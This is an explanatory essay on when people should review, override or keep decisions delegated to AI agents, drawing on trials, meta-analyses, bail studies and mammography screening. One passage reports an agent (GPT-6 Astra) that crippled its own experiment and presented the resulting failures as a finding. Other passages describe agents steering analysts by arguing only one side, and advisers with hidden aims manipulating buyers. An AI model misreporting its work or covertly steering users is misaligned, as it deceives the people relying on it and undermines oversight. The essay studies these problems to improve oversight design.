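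The 38-point and 72-point figures measure different things, so they don't show that honest argument works better than manipulation. The 72 points are the gap between agents arguing for opposite choices, so if analysts would otherwise have split evenly, each agent moved them by about 36. The PNAS participants were also stating preferences about hypothetical purchases, to an adviser that had been given their personality profiles.

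The more useful difference between the two experiments is that a check could have found a fault in only one of them. Someone who compared the fitness trackers with the buyer's needs could have discovered that the recommended one was worse, or that it didn't exist. An equally careful check at Greenfields would have found nothing wrong, because each choice was sound. Asking users whether they were satisfied wouldn't have helped in either case.

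### False consensus

An analyst who adopts an agent's view affects one report, but if a hundred analysts use the same model, they may all adopt the same view, and a reader will take their matching reports as strong confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this false consensus. They found that the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs, which suggests how it could arise. They are also concerned about AI safety research, where reviewers may rely on the same models as the people whose work they review.

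When experts all follow the same model, a panel of them loses the reliability that comes from independent judgment. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, starts from the eighteenth-century result that a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows, provided the advisers are independent and each is right more often than not. If nine independent advisers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 98% of the time, yet all nine agree only about 13% of the time. As Fujie points out, visible disagreement is almost inevitable in a large panel and doesn't mean that the panel has failed. If nine teams instead all follow one model that is right 80% of the time, they always agree, which looks like nine separate opinions, but they are still right only 80% of the time.

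When a choice has no right answer, the loss is different. Nine teams working in their own ways would have given the Greenfields board estimates both above and below the threshold, and the board would have learned that the answer depended on the method. If all nine teams used the same agent, the board might get a single number and not learn this.

Telling AI agents to hold different beliefs may not make their results as varied as those of human analysts. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many teams of social scientists used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' results varied widely, and a reanalysis traced much of the variation to the researchers' attitudes to immigration, which affected choices such as which countries and survey years to include. When the experimenters gave two AI coding agents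 an anti-immigration belief, the agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations in both cases. This is reassuring for anyone worried about politically slanted analysis, but it also means that an organisation seeking a second opinion would probably do better with a different model, or a person who hasn't seen the first answer, than with the same model told to hold a different belief.

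Errors carry the same risk. If every council in the country bought the agent that missed the rule on arrears, they would all refuse people like Pell, and an auditor who compared one council's refusal rate with its neighbours' would find nothing unusual.

### Recording a view first

The simplest remedy is for people to write down their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. KIberblick recommends this to software teams, and the Anthropic researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own. In Pell's council, the screen might require the caseworker to enter an income figure before showing the agent's, so she would have to open the payslips.

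Greenfields offers some indirect evidence that stating a view first may reduce the agent's influence but leave most of it in place. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, compared with 72 overall. But these analysts were not assigned to take a side first, and they may have been more opinionated to begin with. With only 38 cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

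In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this more directly by having 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, which showed its findings either at the start or only after the radiologist had recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Surprisingly, answering first didn't take them longer. Committing to an answer therefore made the radiologists more independent, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

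Recording a first view also makes deference visible, even when it fails to change the outcome. A council that keeps both figures can count how often caseworkers abandon their own, and in which direction. No one could have made that count from the explanations that the Greenfields analysts wrote afterwards.

### Asking for both sides, and forcing people to think

The Greenfields agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option", as the researchers put it. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, and people rarely asked. On 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore propose that agents give the best argument for each option. Turner, who works with data, suggests adding this to the standing instructions that a coding agent reads before each job.

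The proposal is plausible, but the trial did not test it, since every agent in it argued for one side. The closest evidence comes from two other studies from 2026, one by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto and one by the University of Washington, which showed users the decisions an agent had made without being asked. According to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written summary, users deferred less and considered more alternatives, but needed more time or mental effort. Neither study involved coding agents or real stakes, or compared this approach with an agent that asks questions first.

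Two-sided advice can still be biased, because the agent writes both arguments and decides which options to mention. It may make a better case for the option it would have chosen anyway. An adviser with a hidden aim, like those in the PNAS experiment, could look fair while making a strong case for one option and a weak case for the other.

Both remedies are related to cognitive forcing, the practice of designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran the best-known test of this idea with AI in 2021. Their 199 participants tried to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One version of the screen made people choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them click to see it, and a third made them wait for it. Together, these versions reduced over-reliance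 compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation right away. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but deployers may be more worried about other users.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most. The 2026 studies point to the same conflict, and Pipeline Mag concludes that judging an agent's interface only by speed or ease would eliminate the features that keep people thinking. A council that trialled two approval screens and kept the one its caseworkers preferred could easily end up with the one on which they would approve Pell's refusal.

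## Whether a human final say reduces errors

The veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer first disagreed with their AI tool more often, whether it was right or wrong. More disagreement of that kind can make results worse, because when a person overrides an agent (rejects or changes its recommendation), the override corrects a mistake if the agent was wrong and creates one if the agent was right. So the value of giving a person the final say (the right and the practical ability to settle a choice) depends on how many overrides correct mistakes and how many create them.

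### The override condition

Let *e* be the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she overrules. Let *L1* be the loss from a missed error, *L2* the loss from a wrong override, and *k* the cost of reviewing one case.

Without review, the average case costs *e* × *L1*. With review, the errors she misses cost *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L1*, her wrong overrides cost (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L2*, and her time costs *k*. Subtracting one total from the other shows that review helps only if

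*e* × *c* × *L1* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L2* + *k*

Suppose a council's agent handles 1,000 claims and gets 2% of them wrong. A caseworker reviews them all, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrules 3% of the correct recommendations. She catches 8 of the 20 errors, leaving 12, but adds about 29 new ones by overruling correct recommendations. The council ends up with about 41 errors, twice as many as it would have had without her review.

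Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a careful reviewer has many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. If both kinds of error do equal harm and the cost of review is ignored, *f* has to stay below about 0.8% for review to help, or one wrong override for every 120 or so correct recommendations. A manager could also check what share of overrides are right. Under the same assumptions, it must be more than half, and here it is only 8 in 37.

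The limit on *f* falls as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5%, the limit would fall to about 0.2%, and a caseworker who used to reduce errors could start adding them without getting any worse at her job. With an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, the same caseworker would cut 100 errors to about 87.

The answer changes a great deal when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, *f* can be as high as about 8%, and the caseworker's 3% is acceptable. In a benefits office, which mistake does more harm depends on what the agent proposed. A caseworker who misses a wrong refusal leaves a tenant like Ruth Pell unable to pay her rent, while one who overrules a correct refusal gives some help to a person slightly over the income limit. When the agent proposes to grant a claim, a wrong override does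 more harm than a missed error. The council could therefore sensibly have the same caseworker review refusals but not grants, even before it considers reasons other than accuracy for having a person refuse a claim.

Review isn't free, either. At five minutes a claim, 1,000 claims take 83 hours, which is more than ten hours for each error caught.

The values of *c* and *f* tend to move together, although the condition treats them as separate. If the council told its caseworker to be more suspicious, she might catch 80% of the errors but also overrule 6% of the correct recommendations. The total number of errors would then rise from 41 to about 63. She would do better with something that helps her tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, such as a payslip next to the agent's income figure.

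### People and AI together, across hundreds of experiments

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination brought gains when people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

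In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found much the same pattern. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would rank at about the 70th percentile of people working alone, but at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

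These two comparisons are easy to confuse, and a deployer will usually make only the first. A council that tries out an agent will compare caseworkers who have it with caseworkers who don't, and will probably see an improvement. But that improvement could come entirely from the agent. To find out whether the caseworkers add anything, the council also has to score the agent's recommendations before caseworkers change them. Few researchers do this. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis supported the comparison with the better performer.

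The 2026 analysis also found that AI help improved people's performance most on tasks where the AI alone outperformed them. This fits with the losses found in 2024, because people can improve a lot with the AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone.

It is uncertain how far this applies to oversight, because the experiments cover many kinds of collaboration, including creative work, and only some resemble a caseworker approving an agent's output. Results varied widely, and excluding the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues call such patterns exploratory because other features of those experiments might explain them.

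AI agents also did nearly all the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step, and a second agent, built on another company's model, found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. That is encouraging, but a sample of 30 could contain no errors even if nearly one paper in ten had a wrong figure. The agreement with the 2024 results, which people compiled by hand, is probably better evidence that the main finding is sound.

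### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail hearings offer evidence from real decisions. An algorithm recommends either releasing a defendant or holding them in jail until the case is over, based on their estimated risk, and the judge can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges do so because they know something the algorithm doesn't, or whether overrides just reintroduce human bias and error. The decisions come from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

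It is hard to tell whether judges reduce errors when they overrule an algorithm, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge who overrules a recommendation to release someone never gets evidence that she was wrong. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

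Someone who overrides at random rejects the same share of wrong recommendations as of right ones, so *c* equals *f*. If accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one do equal harm, and review takes no resources, the condition then implies that she helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. A single bail recommendation is rarely plainly right or wrong, because it rests on a probability, but the same reasoning applies to a judge's average results.

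Angelova and colleagues report that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overruled it. This is the best reason to be wary of concluding that people should never intervene. A judge may hear in court that the defendant has just found a stable place to live, much as Pell's caseworker could learn about the £330 from a payslip. Some people evidently use such information well. If an organisation let nobody overrule the algorithm, it would prevent the harm done by the others but also lose these people's contribution.

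Those people are hard to identify, though. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims reviewers who each make 20 overrides, and every reviewer is no better than a coin flip. About six will still be right on 14 or more of the 20. The insurer would need far more overrides per person, and reliable outcomes for them, before it gave the top scorers more freedom. Courts and councils are also missing some outcomes. If a council wrongly refuses a tenant who never appeals, the case looks the same in its records as a correct refusal.

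Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at choosing when to override a recommendation. In a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal shortly after it. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

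### Sending only some cases to a person

A reviewer who adds more errors than she fixes when she reviews every case may still help if she reviews only cases where errors are more common. Suppose the council's software flags 100 of the 1,000 claims, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. The caseworker reviews only the flagged claims, at the same 40% and 3% rates as before.

| | No review | All 1,000 claims | 100 random claims | 100 flagged claims |
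|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors nobody reviews | 20 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Errors she reviews but misses | 0 | 12 | 1.2 | 9 |
| Correct recommendations she overrules | 0 | 29.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Total errors | 20 | 41.4 | 22.1 | 16.6 |

About 16.6 errors remain, and the review takes 8 hours instead of 83. The improvement doesn't come from the smaller caseload, as the column for random claims shows. The agent is wrong on 15% of the flagged claims, so the caseworker can wrongly overrule up to about 7% of its correct recommendations before she adds more errors than she removes. She could easily exceed that if the flag itself makes her suspicious. If she wrongly overruled 10%, the total would be 22.5 errors, which is more than with no review.

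The largest real test of this idea is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Lund University explains that two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram, and that breast radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, an AI system gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this arrangement or standard double reading without AI.

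Earlier analyses, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers found with AI. If every reading counts equally, that means only about one scan in eight had a second reader. The final results, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), add a more important outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

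ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, which is right as arithmetic but easy to over-read. It amounts to roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to test whether the AI arrangement was meaningfully worse, and it wasn't. It also didn't raise more false alarms, as both groups had a specificity (the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears) of 98.5%, according to epocrates. So the extra cancers did not come from radiologists calling back more healthy women, which is the screening equivalent of keeping *f* constant while *c* rises.

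MASAI is good evidence that software can direct scarce human attention better than a rule that treats every case alike. It is weaker evidence about the final say itself, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. At least one person read every scan, whereas in the council example 900 claims have no human reader. The AI both routed the scans and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much each helped.

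### Learning to defer, and the confidently wrong agent

The software needs some way to choose which cases to flag. The simplest is to use the agent's confidence. The agent attaches a probability to each answer, and anything below a threshold, say 90%, goes to a person. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a refinement called learning to defer. They trained a model on the human's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it could take account of where the human does better. In its simplest form, the rule is to pass a case on if

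P(person is right) − P(agent is right) > cost of asking

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of working out a self-employed tenant's income correctly from messy accounts, and the caseworker has only a 60% chance. A system that uses a confidence threshold would send her the claim, but one that uses learning to defer would leave it with the agent. On a claim with a handwritten tenancy agreement, the agent might have a 92% chance of being right and the caseworker 99%. The threshold system would leave that claim with the agent, while the learning-to-defer system would send it to her if the seven-point gain in accuracy justified her time.

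Both methods depend on probabilities that match how often the agent is right, and both can fail when it is confidently wrong. Pell's agent had retrieved nothing that mentioned arrears, so a confidence estimate based on the same material would have been high. Her claim would have been one of the five errors outside the flagged hundred, so no caseworker, however skilled, would have seen it.

In principle, learning to defer is more likely than a simple threshold to work here. If past records show caseworkers correcting claims in which one month's pay jumped, the model can learn to pass such claims to a caseworker. But it learns only from mistakes that somebody found. If Pell doesn't appeal, the refusal of her claim goes into the training data as a correct decision, and the model learns that the agent handles claims like hers well.

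With the same caseworker, review reduces the total number of errors only if the 100 flagged claims include at least seven of the agent's 20 errors. If the agent gives most of its wrong answers with high confidence, the flags may pick out claims that are merely unusual, and she will mostly overrule correct answers.

A fixed rule can catch some errors that would be missed by relying on the agent's confidence. Escalation means passing a case or action from the agent to a person because a rule or warning sign calls for it, and the rule need not depend on the agent's assessment of its own work. Pell's earnings for May were about a third higher than in either of the two previous months. A line of ordinary code could send every claim with a jump like that to a caseworker. It would also send her many claims from people who had worked overtime, and it would not catch mistakes that no one at the council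 had thought of.

### One agent, many error rates

The condition has so far treated *e* as a single number, but an agent's error rate can vary widely between tasks. Epoch AI has tested this on its own work, grading the results by hand against the standards it sets for its staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new hire and one attempt per task, with no human help.

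In the tests described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best two models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work these models produced if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

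Hong reports that in the November round, even the two models that top Epoch's index of benchmarks fell short of the standard. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent with high benchmark scores will make few errors on the deployer's own tasks.

Epoch's scores aren't values of *e*, since a report that meets 65% of the criteria doesn't have a 35% chance of being wrong. But they do suggest that *e* is close to 1 for some kinds of work, if an error means output that a manager would send back, and fairly low for others. When nearly everything needs correcting, a reviewer has almost no correct work to spoil, and only the cost of her time counts against her. For the routine charts, she could easily do more harm than good. (Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and a benefits office would have to measure its own.)

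In the October round, an agent was also clearly and confidently wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and capped their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the agent had been required to send researchers only the findings it doubted, they probably wouldn't have reviewed this one. A rule requiring a researcher to review every experimental design would have given them a chance to catch the low cap.

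Sorting by type of task can therefore help where sorting by confidence fails. Suppose the council's 2% average error rate combines 900 simple claims, with a rate of 0.5%, and 100 claims from people with irregular pay, with a rate of 15.5%. The caseworker's review would prevent a net total of about four errors in the irregular claims but add about 25 in the simple ones.

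## Which decisions people should keep, and why

Besides accuracy, there are five arguments for keeping a decision with a person. If only accuracy mattered, an organisation would keep a person wherever her corrections outweighed her wrong overrides and the cost of her time, and leave everything else to the agent. The list of human decisions would then shrink as agents improved, perhaps to nothing. The other five arguments don't all support the same arrangement, and some of them don't require anyone to look at every case.

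### Harm that nobody can undo

When an organisation can reverse a mistake, it loses whatever it spends on finding and repairing the mistake. The full harm of an irreversible mistake remains, so a check is useful only before the action. An irreversible action should therefore get a second judgement first, provided that judgement catches mistakes the first one missed and waiting for it does less harm than those mistakes would.

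In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) classify executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Many cases fall in between. Ruth Pell's council could reverse its refusal in June and pay what it owed her, but that wouldn't help much if she had already lost her home.

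AI companies delegate more to agents than almost anyone else does. Even so, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, people there still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to approve a costly training run, deploy a model or weaken the oversight of agents. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the companies may soon begin to delegate these decisions too.

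Irreversibility on its own is an argument for a second, independent judgement, which for some tasks needn't come from a person. Another agent could supply it faster and more cheaply, but similar agents make similar mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 20 payments in 1,000 wrong, and a second agent built on the same model would make 18 of the same mistakes. The second agent can then prevent two at most. A manager who reads only the first agent's summary may do no better, and an agent from another developer that works from the original invoices might well prevent more mistakes than she does.

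Checks also cause delay, which does harm too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its Claude sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. They also explain why the pressure to remove people grows as agents speed up the rest of the work. Suppose a claim takes ten days, one of which is a caseworker's review. Dropping the review would save a tenth of the time. If agents cut the other nine days to one, dropping it would save half the time, even though the review is as useful as before.

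The harm from leaving an agent idle depends on who is waiting and for what. A tenant waiting for a grant may fall behind with her rent, but a tenant whom the council is about to refuse usually loses little if a caseworker takes another day. When a delay of even a few minutes would do serious damage, as in a cyberattack, people can decide in advance what the agent may do.

### Choices that rest on values

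At Greenfields, the farming cooperative in Anthropic's trial, the evidence left two defensible options for each choice of method. Evidence alone can't settle such a choice, which often depends on a view about what matters, such as whether a large farm should count for more than a small one. The organisation should make the choice itself, because if nobody there decides, the agent will still pick an option and the organisation will have to defend the result as its own.

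*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that a language model's values come from its training and its developer's design decisions, not from its users, and that people who treat its output as neutral information may adopt those values unknowingly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows mathematically that it can be sensible to delegate a particular kind of decision to an agent with different values, as investors do with an adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. But being willing to delegate any decision, whatever it is, requires near-perfect alignment. The theorem concerns idealised reasoners and gives a council no usable threshold, though it supports delegating one type of decision at a time.

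People are biased and inconsistent too, and two caseworkers can reach different answers on the same file. An organisation that has settled its priorities and can put them into words can largely avoid this inconsistency by writing them into the agent's instructions. Bias may also be easier to find in an agent, because an auditor can run the same file through it twice with only the applicant's name changed, which is hard to do with a caseworker. However, an agent's bias affects every file in the same direction, whereas caseworkers' biases differ and partly cancel out.

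Instructions also cover only the choices that someone foresaw. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, warns officials about this in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The note separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts, or is acting in the public interest. Senate committees check whether an automated system might apply preset criteria inflexibly to decisions that officials ought to make on the merits of each case. Writing "reasonable efforts" into an agent's instructions leaves the agent to decide what is reasonable.

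Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in the *Fordham Law Review* that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. If so, comparing a person's bias with an agent's may mean comparing bias in two different decisions.

Still, a person may need to make a value choice only once. The Greenfields board could decide whether the service is for its enrolled farms or its whole membership, write that down, and let an agent run the analysis every year.

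### Someone who can answer

People who lose out from a decision can reasonably expect an explanation and someone who can correct mistakes. An agent can write an explanation, but nobody can shame, sue or fire it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues on similar grounds that agents can't be authors of scientific papers, because they can't be morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the results. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* argues from incentives that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, because several parties could usually have prevented a given harm and each can blame the others.

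Explanations have value beyond correcting mistakes. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes giving reasons as a way to respect the person affected, because it treats her as someone who can judge and criticise the decision, even when she has no right of appeal.

But a person can be responsible for a decision without making it, and Australian law already allows this. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires any provision for automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law then typically treats the system's decision as that person's own. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of an agency, who will never look at the individual case. A tenant whose claim was refused under such a law would know who was responsible, even though perhaps nobody had considered her claim.

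Every agent needs an owner with the power to change what it does. Naming a junior caseworker without that power only gives the organisation someone to blame. But people don't need to make every decision themselves. If a refusal follows from a fixed rule and verified figures, the rule and figures are enough to explain it. If it depends on a judgement about the applicant, a person needs to make that judgement, because the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that led to its action.

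Appealing to a person is not always the best way to correct an automated decision. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, the law professor Aziz Huq imagines an automated grading system in which mostly wealthy parents contest low grades that were correct. If human reviewers gave in to them, more grades would be wrong. Huq concludes that a review must also cover the system's overall performance, which is a job for its owner.

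### Decisions that people owe one another

Some writers think a person should make certain decisions even when neither the results nor who answers for them is in doubt. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that mistakes born of ignorance or prejudice can weigh on a person's conscience, and that conscience makes people spend time on decisions with moral weight. It argues that AI systems lack this capacity, and that it is dehumanising to treat conscience as irrelevant where a person would feel its pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) appeal to "role-reversibility", the principle that those who judge should be open to being judged, as a juror could one day be a defendant. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

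Conscience is a weak reason to leave refusals to a caseworker who must clear eighty a day, because she has no time for the reflection that is supposed to justify her role.

A more general objection is that keeping decisions with people leads to more mistakes once machines are better at making them. If an agent gets 10 cases in 1,000 wrong and a judge gets 30 wrong, insisting on the judge means 20 more wrong decisions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises an article in which Huq found several justifications for a right to a human decision inadequate. He would rather give people a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports similar reasoning in the AI industry, where some think that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational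 or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person. This led to a public dispute in November 2026, in which Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman defended human control. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will.

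Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that some kinds of human judgement are worth keeping even if machines become superior in every utilitarian sense. They say a humane legal system needs mercy, which nobody can automate even in principle. Mercy complicates error counts, because a judge who spares someone the penalty the rules prescribe would be counted as making a mistake. A critic could answer that a machine might learn to be lenient in the same cases. The two sides would then disagree about whether it matters who shows the leniency, and measuring outcomes could not settle that.

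The argument seems strong for a few decisions but weak for most. A woman having a mammogram presumably wants the most accurate reader. A man on trial, or an employee accused of misconduct, may care a lot about who is judging him. Pell's claim depends on arithmetic and a rule about arrears, so she would probably choose whichever reviewer got them right. Where opinions differ, an organisation could let the person affected choose the reviewer.

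### Cases unlike the tests

An organisation knows an agent's error rate only for the kinds of case it has tested. On other kinds, the agent may express just as much confidence even if its error rate is much higher. A person who notices that a case is unusual can stop and find out what is different about it, so unfamiliar cases should go to someone who can recognise them.

Suppose a river floods Pell's town in November and local employers advance their staff a month's wages. The earnings database shows double pay, a pattern that appeared in none of the claims the council used for testing. The agent could refuse hundreds of tenants within a week, with calculations that look sound in every case. A caseworker who lives in the town would probably stop at the second or third claim.

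But she would have to see those claims first, and people also miss unusual cases, especially after months of routine ones. Software doesn't get tired and can compare every new claim with the test cases, so it might detect the jump in refusals before any caseworker did. It probably couldn't connect the jump with the flood, because nothing in the claim files mentions a flood. The council would do best to have software flag oddities and a person with local knowledge investigate them. It should also review this arrangement from time to time, because the argument for it, unlike the argument about what people owe one another, weakens as the agent passes tests on more kinds of case.

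### Six questions and four arrangements

Together, the arguments suggest four possible arrangements: the agent acts alone; the agent acts and a person audits its work afterwards; a person approves each action beforehand; or a person decides, and the agent supplies evidence without recommending anything. An organisation can choose among them by asking six questions about each type of decision.

1. **Contested values.** Does the choice depend on values that reasonable people dispute, or pass judgement on someone's conduct? If so, a person decides. If she can settle the value question for all cases at once, she does that and goes on to the next question.
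2. **Novelty.** Does the case differ from those in the organisation's tests? If so, a person decides until the tests cover such cases.
3. **Reversibility.** Once somebody noticed a mistake, could the organisation put it right completely?
4. **Size and spread.** How much harm would the agent do before anyone noticed, counting every case it handled in the meantime? If this is small, or the answer to question 3 is yes, the agent acts. A person audits a sample unless mistakes would come to light by themselves.
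5. **Checking.** For everything else, can a person check the result against something other than the agent's own account? If so, she approves or rejects it. If not, her approval would mean little, so she decides from the evidence.
6. **Available time.** Would waiting for her do more harm than the mistakes she would prevent? If so, she sets limits in advance, the agent acts within them, and a person audits what it did.

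It is easy to underestimate how widely errors spread, because each case may look minor. OPC lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, divided welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayment of money that many of them didn't owe. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper on safeguards for automated decisions, puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of thousands. A phone call and a refund can fix one wrong debt notice, but refunds couldn't repair the distress and loss of trust caused by errors at that scale.

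The questions overlap with others' proposals. Tomašev and colleagues also sort tasks by how critical, verifiable, reversible and subjective they are. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), which is about shopping and entertainment, sorts decisions by the stakes, whether software can verify the outcome, and how well users can specify what they want. It leaves the low-stakes question "What should I watch tonight?" to the user because she can't specify her taste in advance and no software can check whether she enjoyed the film. Low stakes alone therefore don't make a decision suitable for an agent.

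The table applies the six questions to some common decisions.

| Decision | What matters most | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a £600 claim for storm damage | Small loss, which falls on the insurer | The agent acts and a person audits |
| Refusing the same claim | The loss falls on the customer, who may not contest it | A person approves, or decides if the refusal depends on judgement |
| Ending life-sustaining treatment | Death, and the patient's own values | A person decides |
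| Paying a supplier £400,000 | Hard to recover, easy to check | A person approves |
| Deleting old records | Whether a copy exists | With a copy, the agent acts and a person audits; without one, a person approves |
| Dismissing an employee | A judgement on someone's conduct | A person decides |
| Shutting down an attacked network | Minutes to act | The agent acts within limits set in advance and a person audits |

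None of these ends with the agent acting unaudited. Letting an agent act unaudited suits jobs such as drafting a letter or moving an internal meeting, where the user sees a mistake at once and can fix it.

### Why approval and refusal can differ

Software tools at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) can approve all or part of a routine application but never refuse one or recommend refusal, according to the department's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. For example, a tool may approve an applicant's eligibility for a visitor record, but an officer still does the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's approval. Applications that aren't routine go to an officer for a full review, and officers approve most of those too.

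The asymmetry makes sense for an insurer too. If the agent wrongly approves a £600 claim, the insurer loses a sum it can easily absorb. If it wrongly refuses one, a customer may have to live with a leaking roof. Customers will also want reasons for a refusal, but rarely for a payment. Some US states already require a clinician to make certain health insurance refusals. A refusal for a missed premium is easy to check, so a person can approve the agent's recommendation. A refusal because the customer failed to take "reasonable care" of the roof depends on judgement, so a person should make that decision.

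Approvals also need audits, because a customer who receives too much has little reason to report it, whereas some wrongly refused customers complain. An insurer that relied on complaints would learn nothing about its overpayments, and fraudsters might tell each other that its agent approves claims too readily.

An approve-only agent can still influence refusals. An officer who knows that the software did not approve an application may count this against the applicant. IRCC's *Question Period Note* acknowledges this risk, and officers learn in training that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse. Applicants the software does not approve also wait longer, which is unfair if its criteria for a routine case favour some groups. Reserving refusals for people also doesn't guarantee that anyone explains them properly. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides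 your visa*, Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration describes refusals that state only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay" and don't address the evidence. Fultz considers it almost irrelevant whether a person or a machine produced that wording.

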